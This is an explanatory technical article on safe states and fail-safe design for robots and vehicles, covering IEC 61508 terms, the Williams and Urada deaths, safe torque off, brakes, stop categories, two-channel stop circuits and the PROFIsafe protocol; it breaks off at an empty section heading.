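# Safe states and fail-safe design for robots and autonomous vehicles

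## What a safe state is and who defines it

A safe state is a condition of a machine in which the risk from a given hazard is acceptably low. Engineers choose a safe state in advance for each hazard they foresee, then design the machine to reach it when a part fails or a person comes too close. For a factory robot arm, the safe state is usually standstill with the motors unpowered. Other machines need a working controller to reach a safe state. A walking robot falls over when its motors lose power, an aircraft comes down, and a car that stops abruptly in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Fail-safe design is the wider practice of arranging a machine so that its failures lead towards a safe state.

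### A death in a parts store

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford worker, died in January 1979 at the company's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant kept castings in a five-storey automated store from a division of Litton Industries. One-ton carts on rubber wheels ran through the racks and used mechanical arms to put castings on the shelves or take them off. According to trial testimony in the Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), the machine had been giving workers apparently wrong counts of the parts in stock, and Williams climbed the rack at someone's request to fetch parts by hand. The arm of a cart hit him in the head. The judges in the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987) describe a transfer vehicle that struck him from behind and crushed him on the third level, where he had gone to investigate a malfunction. (They date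 the death to 26 January, the newspaper to the 25th.)

A jury awarded his family $10 million against Litton, which then settled for less and admitted no negligence. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the family had claimed that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Litton's case against Ford suggests that the machine had at least a lock-out system, which shuts a machine down and prevents a restart while someone is inside. Litton argued that Ford had agreed to let nobody into the storage area unless the lock-out was on (Levin, 1989, *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Michigan Supreme Court). The courts rejected Litton's claim on a point of indemnity law, so they never had to decide whether the lock-out had been off.

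The machine's carts should have been stationary and unable to start from before Williams stepped onto the rack until after he had left it. Standstill was a suitable safe state because a wheeled cart does not topple when its motor loses power, but nothing stopped the carts. A lock-out that someone had switched on, a gate switch that cut the power, or a sensor on the cart could have done so. The faults described in the trial testimony were wrong stock counts and slow operation, and a cart that moves exactly as commanded can kill a man in its path. A machine therefore has to reach its safe state when a person is in danger, whether or not anything in it has broken.

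### From hazard to safety function

Most of the vocabulary comes from Part 4 of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997). A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, caused either directly or through damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is "freedom from unacceptable risk". In Flat Rock the hazard was a moving one-ton cart, and the risk depended on how often people went into the racks and how badly a cart would hurt them.

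IEC 61508 ties acceptable risk to "the current values of society", but Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that this leaves open who does the accepting. He points out that German roads count as safe under this definition, because people kept driving on them while more than 5,000 a year were dying, and that the same is true of roads everywhere else. The objection is sound, and nothing in the standard really resolves it. In practice, whoever carries out the risk assessment for a particular machine decides which risks are acceptable, and this is usually the manufacturer or the firm that installs it.

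In November 2007 an Airbus A340 overran the runway at Quito and was scrapped. American aviation rules count that as an accident, but under IEC 61508 it was not even a "hazardous event", because no one was hurt. Ladkin doubts that this is a sensible choice of concepts. For a robot designer, it means that a machine may be wrecked on the way to a safe state, provided that no one is injured.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It covers a switch on the gate of a robot's safety fence, for example, because the switch protects people only if the switch, its wiring and the controller all work. It doesn't cover the fence itself, which protects people by physically blocking their way. Stopping the robot when the gate opens is a safety function, which means a specified action whose failure would raise the risk.

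Schneider Electric's glossary *Functional Safety Terminology* reproduces a more formal wording from IEC 61800-5-2, the standard for electric drives. There a safety function serves to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". A safe state is therefore specific to one danger, and a condition that removes that danger can create another.

### The IEC 61508 definition and its note

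IEC 61508-4 defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". The EUC, or equipment under control, is the arm, press or vehicle, as distinct from the system that controls it. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) credits the same point to Kopetz, a writer on real-time computing, who treats a safe state as a condition of the controlled object and not of the computer. A controller that detects its own fault and shuts itself down has not produced a safe state if the arm it was holding up then drops onto someone.

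According to a note that follows the definition, a machine may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before it reaches the final one. In some situations, the note adds, "a safe state exists only so long as" the equipment "is continuously controlled", whether for a short time or indefinitely. Much of the argument about walking robots and automated cars depends on this point about continuous control.

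The idea of an active safe state, one that lasts only while a controller keeps working, was already in the 1997 text, so it is not a recent invention of robot makers. It also appears in the process industries. *What is Safe state?*, Instrumentation Tools' short practitioners' guide to IEC 61511-1, mentions safe states that exist only while the process keeps running.

The note makes a balanced stand or a controlled glide a candidate for a safe state, but gives no method for showing that the control is dependable enough. If safety lasts only while a controller works, that controller performs a safety function, and its designer has to demonstrate its dependability on a standard scale, either the safety integrity level (SIL) of IEC 61508, from 1 to 4, or the performance level (PL) of ISO 13849-1, from a to e. Designers of fixed arms can mostly avoid this requirement for the program that plans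 the arm's movements, because a separate, much simpler circuit can cut the power.

In the introduction to the 1997 text, IEC leaves out the concept of "fail safe", reasoning that it may help when failure modes are well defined and complexity is fairly low, but does not suit the full range of systems the standard covers. IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition still does not explicitly use the concept, but it accepts fail-safe and "inherently safe" principles if the design also meets the relevant clauses.

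### An arm, a car's steering and a standing humanoid

A fail-passive machine stays safe without further control once its energy is gone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists fixed industrial arms, collaborative robots (which share a workspace with people), and automated guided vehicles as examples. A stop removes the machine's power and brings it to a harmless standstill, and certifiers already have standards for approving this approach.

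Steering in a moving car cannot work that way, because a car at speed without working steering is not safe. It has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault, at least long enough for the car to reach a safe state. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) sets a stricter requirement for lane keeping. After at least one fault, the function should still meet the requirements of ASIL D, the most demanding level on the car industry's safety scale.

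Terminology in this area is inconsistent. In that paper, "fail active" describes a function that fails with no countermeasure, while *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* records a usage in which a "fail-active" system remains partly operational. Anyone comparing two suppliers' specifications should check which meaning each supplier uses.

A standing humanoid is the standard example of an active safe state. Its motors make constant small corrections to keep it upright, and without power it falls. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore defines the safe state as a balanced standstill that depends on the robot's own control policy, and finds no certified way yet to reach it. Strictly, "active" describes the state, and "fail-operational" describes the system that maintains it. A humanoid can stay standing through a fault only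 if its balance control is fail-operational.

### Why the task decides the end condition

The same paper calls a stop of classic machinery "unconditionally safe". That is too strong, even for a fixed arm, because whether stopping is safe depends on what the arm is doing at the time.

If a robot arm is carrying a casting with an electromagnet, cutting all power keeps the arm from hitting someone but drops the casting, which could fall on them. The safe state is therefore the arm at rest with the magnet still on. Alternatively, the robot could use a gripper held shut by a spring, which would keep hold of the casting without power.

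Suppose the arm has pinned a person against a post. Brakes that lock the arm in place also lock it against the person's chest. Stopping ends the original hazard but leaves another, so the safe state must let rescuers move the arm away, by hand or under slow control. If the arm is instead carrying a hot forging, a spring-closed gripper will hold on to it when power is removed, but the part stays hot in mid-air, next to cables and within reach of whoever comes to clear the fault. It is better to finish the movement, set the forging down in a tray and only then remove power, unless somebody is in the way, in which case the arm has to stop at once, still holding the forging. One robot doing one job can therefore need different safe states for different triggers. The sequence of finishing the movement, setting down the forging and removing power is an example of the intermediate states in IEC's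 note.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) writes in *Physical AI Safety* that physical actions are not "atomic" in the programmer's sense, and that stopping one midway can create new risks. He recommends that engineers define and approve the exits from each action beforehand, then test the system by withdrawing its authorisation at random moments and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. Random timing is sensible because an arm that stops safely with an empty gripper may not do so half a second after picking something up.

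A machine's safe state should be chosen early in its design. In the sixteen-step life cycle that Ladkin describes, the third step is hazard and risk analysis, followed by setting the overall safety requirements and then allocating each requirement to a part of the system. The IEC defines the term "safe state", but the people who do the hazard and risk analysis decide what that state is for a given machine.

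### Normal, protective and emergency stops

A normal stop ends or pauses work when nothing is wrong. An operator presses a button or the program ends, and the ordinary control system stops the machine. Gill-Lakhowal's case of withdrawn authorisation is closer to a normal stop than to the other kinds because, as he notes, an action can be safe but unauthorised.

A protective stop starts automatically when a safeguard, such as a light curtain, laser scanner or gate switch, detects a problem. In the *Glossaries* of one robot arm's manual, the triggers also include a breach of a safety limit, such as a limit on speed or force, and a fault in the safety-related part of the controller.

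An emergency stop requires a person to act deliberately, typically by pressing a red button. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* treats it as a supplementary function, in line with ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1, and two early deaths illustrate why it cannot be the main safeguard. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, recounts the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, in 1981. Opening the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it, accidentally set the arm moving and died under it. His colleagues saw the accident but did not know the controls, and could not help him until someone powered the robot down. In the other death, in Flat Rock, nobody was watching, and half an hour passed before anyone found Williams. An emergency-stop button would not have helped him, but a protective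 stop or a lock-out might have saved his life.

The standards define three stop categories by what happens to the machine's power. In category 0 it is cut immediately, in category 1 it is cut after controlled braking, and in category 2 it stays on after the machine has stopped.

### The standards and their force

| Standard | Subject | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry | Basic safety publication, a foundation for sector standards |
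| ISO 13849-1 | Safety-related parts of machine controls, rated by PL | General machinery standard |
| IEC 62061 | Safety-related machine controls, rated by SIL | Machinery standard within the IEC 61508 framework |
| IEC 60204-1 | Electrical equipment of machines, including stop categories | General machinery standard |
| ISO 13850 | The emergency stop function | General machinery standard |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots (Part 1) and complete robot installations (Part 2) | Standard for one type of machine |
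| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | Sector adaptation of IEC 61508 |

The ISO documents come from the International Organization for Standardization, a sister body of IEC. A sector's own standard, if it has one, takes precedence over IEC 61508, and committees try to keep terms consistent across standards. For instance, IEC (2021) revised IEC 62061 to match the definitions in IEC 61508-4, and also extended it to non-electrical technologies.

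None of these documents is a law. IEC describes its publications as "recommendations for international use" and leaves certification to independent bodies. However, laws and regulators can give the documents legal force. English law requires employers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and Ladkin reports that the British safety regulator uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system meets that test. He adds that in some countries, failing to follow the standard can sometimes be a criminal offence.

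If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which the European Union lists in its Official Journal, it can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU product directive, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), but a manufacturer may still cite compliance with it to support a declaration of conformity.

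IEC 61508 is also about to change. The current definitions come from the second edition (IEC, 2010). Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new Part 1 will clarify how artificial intelligence falls within its scope, but IEC (2026) limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to outside guidance for the rest.

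## How torque is removed and a robot arm is brought to rest

The electric motor that drives each joint of an industrial arm produces torque only while electronics feed it a precisely timed pattern of current. A safety circuit can therefore remove the torque by interrupting that pattern, without disconnecting the mains supply. Removing the torque is not enough to bring the arm to rest, because the arm's momentum and weight can keep it moving.

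### How an inverter makes torque

The motor gets its current from an inverter. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2019), a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes the inverter's three stages. A rectifier turns alternating current from the mains into direct current. A capacitor smooths the voltage and stores some energy. Transistors, switching very fast, then produce alternating current at the voltage and frequency the motor needs at that moment.

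Six transistors drive the motor, one pair for each of its three windings. In each pair, the upper transistor connects the winding to the positive side of the direct-current supply, and the lower one connects it to the negative side. A microprocessor switches between them thousands of times a second and varies how long each stays on (pulse-width modulation), so that the average voltage on the winding rises and falls in a smooth wave. The waves on the three windings are a third of a cycle apart, and together they produce a rotating magnetic field that pulls the rotor round. Current has to enter through one winding and leave through another, so the motor produces no torque unless an upper and a lower transistor in different pairs are on together.

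Most transistor failures stop the motor or weaken it. A transistor that short-circuits while driving the motor blows a fuse or destroys its neighbours, and one that stops conducting reduces the torque. Werner and colleagues say that interference or a damaged transistor cannot produce a rotating field by chance, because the required pulse pattern is too complex.

The more worrying faults occur in the inverter's signal and control inputs, where a false signal can make the microprocessor generate a valid but unintended pulse pattern. The motor may then start unexpectedly, speed up or stop braking. A safety function therefore can't rely on the microprocessor alone to stop the pulses.

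### Two ways to block the pulses

Safe torque off (STO) blocks the pulses that the microprocessor sends to the transistors. In many inverters, these pulses pass through optocouplers, which transmit signals as light so that no current can flow between the two sides. If a safety circuit cuts the optocouplers' supply voltage, no pulses reach the transistors, even if the microprocessor keeps sending them. The transistors stay off and the rotating field disappears.

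A single shut-off path through the microprocessor can reach at most performance level b, which is too low for most machines. Designers therefore add an independent second channel. They may combine the optocoupler cut-off with a command that disables the controller, or they may give the three upper transistors one shut-off path and the three lower transistors another. The motor needs both groups to draw current, so either channel can remove the torque if the other fails.

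Texas Instruments' *Implementing STO functionality with diagnostic and monitoring for industrial motor drives* (2019) describes a variant of safe torque off (STO) that cuts power to the gate drivers, the chips that switch the transistors on and off. A gate driver needs one power supply on its input side and another on its output side, and each STO channel cuts one of them. The motor can run only while both STO inputs receive 24 volts, so a broken wire has the same effect as a stop command. In tests, the gate driver signalled the loss of its supply 2.8 milliseconds after a stop command on the first channel and 7.6 milliseconds after one on the second. A joint turning at 180 degrees per second moves about 1.4 degrees in 7.6 milliseconds.

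Two shut-off channels are of little use if one has failed unnoticed. A power switch stuck on, for instance, leaves the machine running normally with only one working shut-off path. Texas Instruments has the microcontroller send short test pulses to detect this fault. Some inverters can't test a channel without interrupting the machine. Under the drive standard IEC 61800-5-2, one test a year is enough for these inverters at performance level d, but the most demanding designs at level e need one a day.

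A contactor, a heavy electrically operated switch, can also remove torque by disconnecting the whole inverter from the mains. Werner and colleagues note that the capacitor then has to recharge before the motor can move again, and that the inrush of current wears out the contacts, particularly with older inverters. STO avoids both problems but leaves the inverter live.

### What safe torque off does not do

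Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of a drive manual, describes safe torque off (STO) as a function meant to help prevent an unintended start-up, "not stop a motor". *The Safe torque off function*, a chapter in another drive manual, lists it as both prevention of start-up and an uncontrolled stop. The two descriptions are compatible because STO removes the motor's torque, and friction, gravity or a brake then determines when and where the joint stops. Without a brake, a fast motor with a heavy load may coast for a long time.

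Safe torque off (STO) doesn't hold up a load. A shoulder joint that supports a raised arm needs continuous torque to stay still, so the arm starts to fall as soon as STO removes the torque. STO also doesn't monitor the position of a stationary joint.

Safe torque off (STO) does not protect against electric shock, because dangerous voltage may remain in the inverter and at the motor's terminals. *Functional safety*, a guide from the drive and robot maker ABB, distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends movement, from emergency switching-off, which disconnects the electricity and needs an isolating switch. Werner and colleagues warn that controls labelled "emergency off" are often only emergency stops, so an electrician who trusts the label may open a live cabinet. For people who have to enter a machine, ABB adds a lockable switch to STO.

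Even with STO active, a motor can twitch. If an upper transistor in one pair and a lower transistor in another both short-circuit, direct current flows through two windings and sets up a fixed magnetic field. The rotor snaps into line with this field and stops. The largest possible movement is 180 degrees divided by the number of pole pairs, the north-south pairs of magnetic poles in the motor. With four pole pairs, the motor shaft could jerk by 45 degrees. A joint without a gearbox would move just as far, but one behind a 100:1 gearbox would move by less than half a degree, or about 8 millimetres at the end of a one-metre arm. Werner and colleagues ask designers to check whether the jerk could hurt anyone.

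### Spring-applied brakes

An electric current holds the brake in a robot joint open against a spring, which closes the brake if the power fails, according to the safety-equipment maker Pilz. Safe brake control (SBC) is the drive function that switches this current through a safety-rated output. In the arms that Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* describes, an immediate power cut always uses both safe torque off (STO) and SBC, because the joints would otherwise keep turning under their own inertia.

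Manufacturers mostly intend these brakes to hold a joint that has already stopped. Doosan Robotics warns that frequent use of STO on a moving arm wears the brakes and shortens the life of the gears, and Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* advises against such stops unless they are unavoidable. Schneider Electric's *Run-On Motions of the Robot for Risk Analysis* tells users not to treat the motor's holding brake as a functional safety device and to allow for its failure in their safety analysis. However, an arm that loses power while moving may have nothing else to stop it.

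A worn brake can fail with little warning. According to DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), an information sheet from the German accident insurers, wear or oil can reduce the braking torque until a vertical axis sinks or drops. Where someone may briefly reach under the axis, DGUV recommends an automatic brake test at least every eight hours or once a shift, at 1.3 times the load's torque. Where people have to work with their whole body under the axis, it calls for a redundant device, such as a second brake.

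Kollmorgen's *SBT (Safe Brake Test)* sets out how one drive carries out the test:

1. With the joint stationary, the drive spends up to 200 milliseconds measuring the load on the motor.
2. The brake closes, for which the drive allows up to 300 milliseconds.
3. The motor pushes against the closed brake, building up to 130 per cent of the greatest torque the application can produce.
4. The drive holds that torque, for half a second by default, and measures any slip.
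5. If the axis moves further than a set tolerance (5 degrees by default), the brake has failed the test. Otherwise the torque ramps down and the brake opens again.

Manufacturers differ on what happens after a failed brake test. Kollmorgen requires an external safety controller to prohibit further operation. The ABB robots covered by *Programming and testing* may keep working at reduced speed until they pass a new test. ABB's *Brake testing* (2023) gives a manual check for a collaborative arm, in which someone moves each joint to the position of greatest load, switches the motors off and watches for movement. This is easy to do, but it tests the brake against only the load itself, so a brake with almost no margin left would pass.

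None of these tests measures how quickly a brake can stop a moving joint, because friction between sliding surfaces differs from friction between surfaces at rest. DGUV therefore warns that an arm may pass its static test and still overrun slightly in an emergency. Stopping performance must be measured during actual stops. Universal Robots' *Testing Stopping Performance* recommends doing this periodically, unless the robot already monitors its stopping time or distance as a safety function, and notes that longer stops may require changes to the safeguards around the arm.

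### Stop categories and drive functions

The stop categories of IEC 60204-1 apply to a whole machine, while IEC 61800-5-2 defines functions that a single drive can provide. The table matches the categories to the functions, following Werner and colleagues.

| Function in IEC 61800-5-2 | What it does | Stop category in IEC 60204-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off (STO) | Removes torque-producing power at once | 0 |
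| Safe stop 1, timed (SS1-t) | Starts braking, then triggers STO after a fixed delay | 1 |
| Safe stop 1, ramp monitored (SS1-r) | Brakes, checks the rate of slowing, then triggers STO near standstill | 1 |
| Safe stop 2 (SS2) | Brakes, then changes to safe operating stop | 2 |
| Safe operating stop (SOS) | Keeps the motor powered and holding its position, and monitors for movement | The end state of category 2 |
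| Safely limited speed (SLS) | Checks that a working machine stays below a speed limit | None |

The difference between the two forms of SS1 matters most when the braking fails. In SS1-t, nothing monitors the motor during the delay. The motor may run on at full speed, or even accelerate, until the timer triggers STO. SS1-r compares the actual slowing with the expected ramp and triggers STO soon after the two diverge. Werner and colleagues give the example of a sugar centrifuge whose drum, weighing a tonne or more, has gone out of balance. If a faulty drive sped it up during an unmonitored delay, the drum could break loose, so they consider SS1-r essential there. The attraction of SS1-t is that it can do without the speed measurements and calculations that monitoring requires. (The standard also defines a third form, in which the safety function itself controls the braking, but they knew of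 no product that used it.)

Safe stop 2 (SS2) suits work in which a power cut would do damage. If an operator opens a machine tool's guard to measure a half-finished part, cutting the motor's power could lose the exact position and spoil the part. Under safe operating stop (SOS), the drive keeps controlling the motor so that it resists outside forces, and triggers safe torque off (STO) if the axis moves too far. SOS is therefore an active safe state that falls back on a passive one, which works for a tool slide because cutting its power is safe. Safely-limited speed (SLS) lets a machine move slowly while someone sets it up, and triggers a safe stop if the machine exceeds the limit. No single speed is safe for every machine, so the limit must come from the standard for that type of machine or from a risk assessment.

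Almost all these functions need two processors that measure speed or position independently and compare results, whereas STO needs only a fairly simple circuit. This difference can show in the ratings, as with Doosan Robotics, which gives its category 0 stop performance level e and its category 1 and 2 stops the lower level d. A draft amendment to the drive standard may also keep machine learning out of all these functions, including STO. The catalogue overview of CENELEC's *EN 61800-5-2:2017/prA1:2026* (2026) describes a restriction on artificial intelligence in drive safety functions, on the grounds that no proven framework exists for showing its integrity. Voting on the draft closed in May 2026, and the catalogue lists September 2027 for publication. Designers could still use a learned program to plan the arm's movements.

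### Emergency stops and the manuals

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1. ABB explains that after an emergency stop, the machine must be unable to start until a person deliberately restarts it, even if the button has been released. Category 2 suits this requirement poorly because the motor stays powered, so the machine stays still only if the drive detects and corrects any movement.

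Werner and colleagues leave the choice between categories 0 and 1 to each machine's risk assessment, with stopping time as the deciding factor. An immediate power cut (category 0) depends on fewer working parts, but controlled braking (category 1) often stops a heavy machine sooner. DGUV prefers category 1 wherever the risk assessment allows it, to avoid needless brake wear. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020) nevertheless gives category 0 as the default for the emergency stop and category 1 for protective stops, though users can change both. On the UR10e, a collaborative arm from Universal Robots, the emergency stop is category 1 and the safeguard stop is category 2, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). Only a fault or the breach of a safety limit triggers category 0 on that arm. DGUV's reasoning about wear seems sound for everyday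 stops, but in a rare emergency wear matters less than how far the arm travels and whether the stop still works when something has broken.

Manufacturers' manuals differ in how they define the stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes its category 2 stops as either SS1 or SS2, although SS1 in the drive standard ends with the torque off and therefore belongs to category 1. Doosan Robotics also assigns category 2 to a "reflex stop", in which the arm first yields to the force of a collision and then holds its position. A comparison of two arms should therefore cover what each motor and brake does after the stop signal, and whether the power is on at the end.

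### One joint, with numbers

The figures below are illustrative and describe no particular robot. A joint is turning at 180 degrees per second, or 3.14 radians per second, when a stop begins. In a category 1 stop, its motor slows it at a steady 10 rad/s². The joint comes to rest after 0.31 seconds, and the angle it covers is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

3.14² ÷ (2 × 10) ≈ 0.49 radians ≈ 28 degrees

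A tool one metre from the joint travels about 49 centimetres in that time.

In a category 0 stop, the torque disappears immediately but the brake engages 0.1 seconds later, so the joint coasts through 18 degrees before braking begins. If the brake then slows it at the same 10 rad/s², the joint turns about 46 degrees in total, and the tool travels 31 centimetres farther than in the controlled stop. To match the controlled stop's 28 degrees, the brake would have to slow the joint at about 27 rad/s², with correspondingly higher loads on the gears. Some brakes grip hard enough to make the category 0 stop shorter than the controlled one. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* treats category 0 as the strictest stop of the KUKA iiwa arm.

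Gravity can make the difference much larger. Suppose the arm is swinging downwards and its weight alone would speed up the free joint at 5 rad/s². By the time the brake engages, the joint has turned 19 degrees and reached 209 degrees per second. The brake must now work against the weight as well, so the same braking torque slows the joint at only 5 rad/s². If the torque from the arm's weight stayed constant, the joint would turn another 76 degrees before stopping, for a total of about 95. This figure is rough because that torque changes with the arm's angle. Still, a stopping distance measured on a level movement can greatly understate the distance needed on a downward one. Installers need the worst realistic case when they decide how far from the arm to place a fence or scanner.

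The same joint can travel farther if its braking is not monitored. Suppose, again ignoring gravity, that SS1-t has a delay of 0.4 seconds and the motor's braking fails undetected. The joint turns 72 degrees before STO takes effect, then another 46 degrees as in a category 0 stop, for a total of 118 degrees. If SS1-r were used instead and detected the failure after 0.05 seconds, the total would be 55 degrees.

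### Leaving the path

Normally, the controller coordinates the joints so that the tool follows a planned path. A category 0 stop ends that coordination. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the robot may deviate from its programmed path. For example, if the arm is moving its tool along a straight line, the elbow may stop while the heavier shoulder is still turning, and the tool swings off the line in an arc. Even if the programmer checked the straight line for obstacles, they probably did not check the arc.

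In a category 1 stop, the controller can slow all the joints in proportion so that the tool stays on its path. Universal Robots describes its category 1 stops this way, but other manufacturers' stops may not do this. KUKA distinguishes an ordinary category 1 stop from a "path maintaining" one, and Doosan Robotics describes its category 1 stop as the greatest possible deceleration of all joints, without promising to maintain the path.

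Staying on the path also requires a working drive. While the joint slows, the inverter has to keep switching its transistors in the right pattern and send the moving arm's energy back to the mains or into a resistor that turns it into heat. According to Werner and colleagues, designers must expect to lose this braking if a transistor short-circuits during the stop. Schneider Electric states that the controlled part of its drive's category 1 stop is neither monitored nor safety-related and will not perform as defined in a power outage or after an error.

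A power cut to the control system turns a planned category 1 stop into something closer to category 0, with the brakes closing and the arm leaving its path. For its robots, Schneider Electric recommends a battery-backed 24-volt supply, which keeps the controller running long enough to make a controlled stop using the electrical energy left in the system and the arm's momentum. This backup does not help if an inverter breaks. Doosan Robotics arms switch to safe torque off (STO) whenever they fail to slow as expected, so even an arm that normally stops under control needs enough clear space around it for an uncontrolled stop.

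## How a stop signal reaches the motors and how its failure rate is calculated

A robot's brakes and safe torque off (STO) circuits act only when a stop signal reaches them. Engineers divide the signal's route into detection, evaluation and reaction. They estimate how often each part fails dangerously and add the three rates, because such a failure in any part prevents the stop.

### Detection, evaluation and reaction

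Emergency-stop buttons, light curtains and laser scanners are detection devices. Pressing an emergency-stop button opens its electrical contacts. A light curtain sends a row of infrared beams from one post to another and switches off its outputs when something blocks a beam. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across the floor, measures the distance to whatever reflects it, and switches off its outputs if an object is inside a programmed zone.

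A safety relay or a safety controller evaluates the stop signal. A safety relay has a fixed function and often serves a single button or gate. A safety controller is an industrial computer with built-in self-checks, and it can handle many devices and apply different rules to each. Either unit compares its inputs and, if they signal a stop, switches off the outputs that allow the motors to run.

In the reaction part, those outputs hold two contactors closed or keep a drive's STO inputs at 24 volts. When the outputs switch off, the contactors open or the drive blocks the pulses to the motor. For a category 1 stop, the safety controller first signals the drive to brake, then switches off the outputs after a delay.

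### Two channels and their hidden faults

An emergency stop button with one contact and one wire does not work if the contact sticks. The manual from Wieland Electric, a maker of safety relays, gives example circuits for three versions of an emergency stop. The one-channel version reaches performance level (PL) c, the two-channel version reaches PL d, and a two-channel version that also detects short circuits between the channels reaches PL e.

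A two-channel stop button has two contacts, each with its own wire to the controller. In Phoenix Contact's *Details of the application example*, current flows through both contacts while the machine is allowed to run, and pressing the button interrupts both. The controller compares the two signals. If only one disappears, it still stops the machine, and the mismatch shows that the other channel is faulty.

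A crushed cable can defeat this comparison. If the two wires touch, current from one can feed the other, so both inputs match even when only one contact opens. Nobody notices the fault while both contacts work, but if one later sticks closed, its current reaches both inputs even when someone presses the button, and the machine keeps running. To find the short circuit in time, the controller briefly interrupts the supply to each contact at a different moment. If one of these test pulses appears on the wrong input, the wires are touching.

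Contactors need similar checks because their contacts can weld together. The motor's current passes through two contactors in series, so either can interrupt it. Each also has a small auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, that signals to the controller whether the contactor has opened. If one has welded, the other still cuts the power, and the controller blocks the next start. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, point out that this check works only when the contactor receives a command to open. A circuit that nobody has used for years could therefore have two undetected faults. They cite a requirement to test such outputs at least once a month at PL e, and at least once a year in two-channel circuits at PL d.

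After any stop, the controller latches its outputs off until someone has removed the cause and operated a separate reset. Without the latch, a person could walk through a light curtain and stand unseen behind it, and the arm would start again as soon as the beams were clear.

### When the signal disappears

A stop button with normally closed contacts lets the machine run only while current flows through the circuit. Pressing the button opens the circuit and stops the machine. A broken wire, a loose terminal or a dead power supply also interrupts the current and stops the machine. If pressing the button closed the circuit instead, a broken wire would disable the button, and nobody would know until an emergency.

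European law applies the same principle to radio controls. Lundteigen's *Machine Safety* (2026), a Norwegian university text, explains that the Machinery Directive requires a machine with a wireless control to stop automatically when it does not receive the correct signal, including when the transmission is lost.

A network needs a watchdog timer to achieve this. The voltage on a broken wire disappears at once, but a computer that has lost its connection still has the last message in memory, and that message may have been "run". The timer counts down from a set time, and each valid new message restarts it. If it reaches zero, the receiving device goes to its safe state. Siemens researchers tested this by cutting the communication to a humanoid robot in four different ways. The robot's safe state was a balanced standstill.

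The watchdog time has to be long enough that brief radio interference does not stop production, but short enough that the machine does not keep moving for too long after the connection fails. With a watchdog time of 200 milliseconds, a joint turning at 180 degrees per second can move 36 degrees before it begins to stop.

Watchdog timers also supervise processors. The program restarts the timer on every cycle, so the timer runs out if the program hangs. A single fault could disable both the program and the timer if they share a chip, so Hauke and colleagues accept this arrangement only if the chip meets special rules for separating the two.

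### Safety messages over an ordinary network

PROFIsafe is a protocol for sending safety messages over ordinary factory networks, by cable or radio. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) calls the network a "black channel", meaning that the protocol relies on none of the network's own error checks. Messages may be lost, repeated, delayed, corrupted, put in the wrong order or delivered to the wrong device. The sender and receiver detect these errors with four measures:

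- **Monitoring number.** Both sides generate the same sequence of 32-bit numbers. They never transmit the number itself, but include it in the calculation of a checksum, so an old or repeated message fails the check.
- **Watchdog.** Only a message with the next number in the sequence restarts the timer.
- **Codename.** Each connection has its own identifier, which exposes messages from the wrong sender.
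- **Checksum.** A 32-bit value calculated from the message reveals corrupted data.

The monitoring number is long because network switches can store messages and release them later. A single bit that alternated between 0 and 1 would detect one repeated message, but it could miss an old "run" message released when its bit happened to match.

After an error, the protocol replaces the data with zeros, which normally remove power. Some equipment, such as a burner fan, may need to keep running to be safe, so the protocol can instead command a device to enter its own safe state. An operator normally has to acknowledge the error before the machine may run again.

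PROFIBUS & PROFINET International gives a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for the protocol on any network. That upper bound is 1 per cent of the limit for safety integrity level (SIL) 3. Hauke and colleagues report that the rules for testing safety networks set the same 1 per cent ceiling.

A bad network does not raise the figure, because it would stop the machine so often that its owner would have to repair the network. The OPC Foundation's specification of a similar protocol, OPC UA Safety, states that a safety function using the protocol becomes practically unusable if errors occur more often than once in 6, 60 or 600 minutes, depending on the SIL. At the strictest limit, 600 minutes, designers can therefore assume at most 0.1 errors per hour. The checksum misses at most 4 in 10 billion errors, so the dangerous failure rate is at most 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

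This reasoning covers accidental errors. An attacker could calculate a valid checksum for a forged message, so PROFIBUS & PROFINET International has separate security requirements for wireless links and internet-connected networks. It also warns that adding the protocol to an ordinary device does not make it a safety device, because the protocol cannot detect errors inside the device.

### Random and systematic failures

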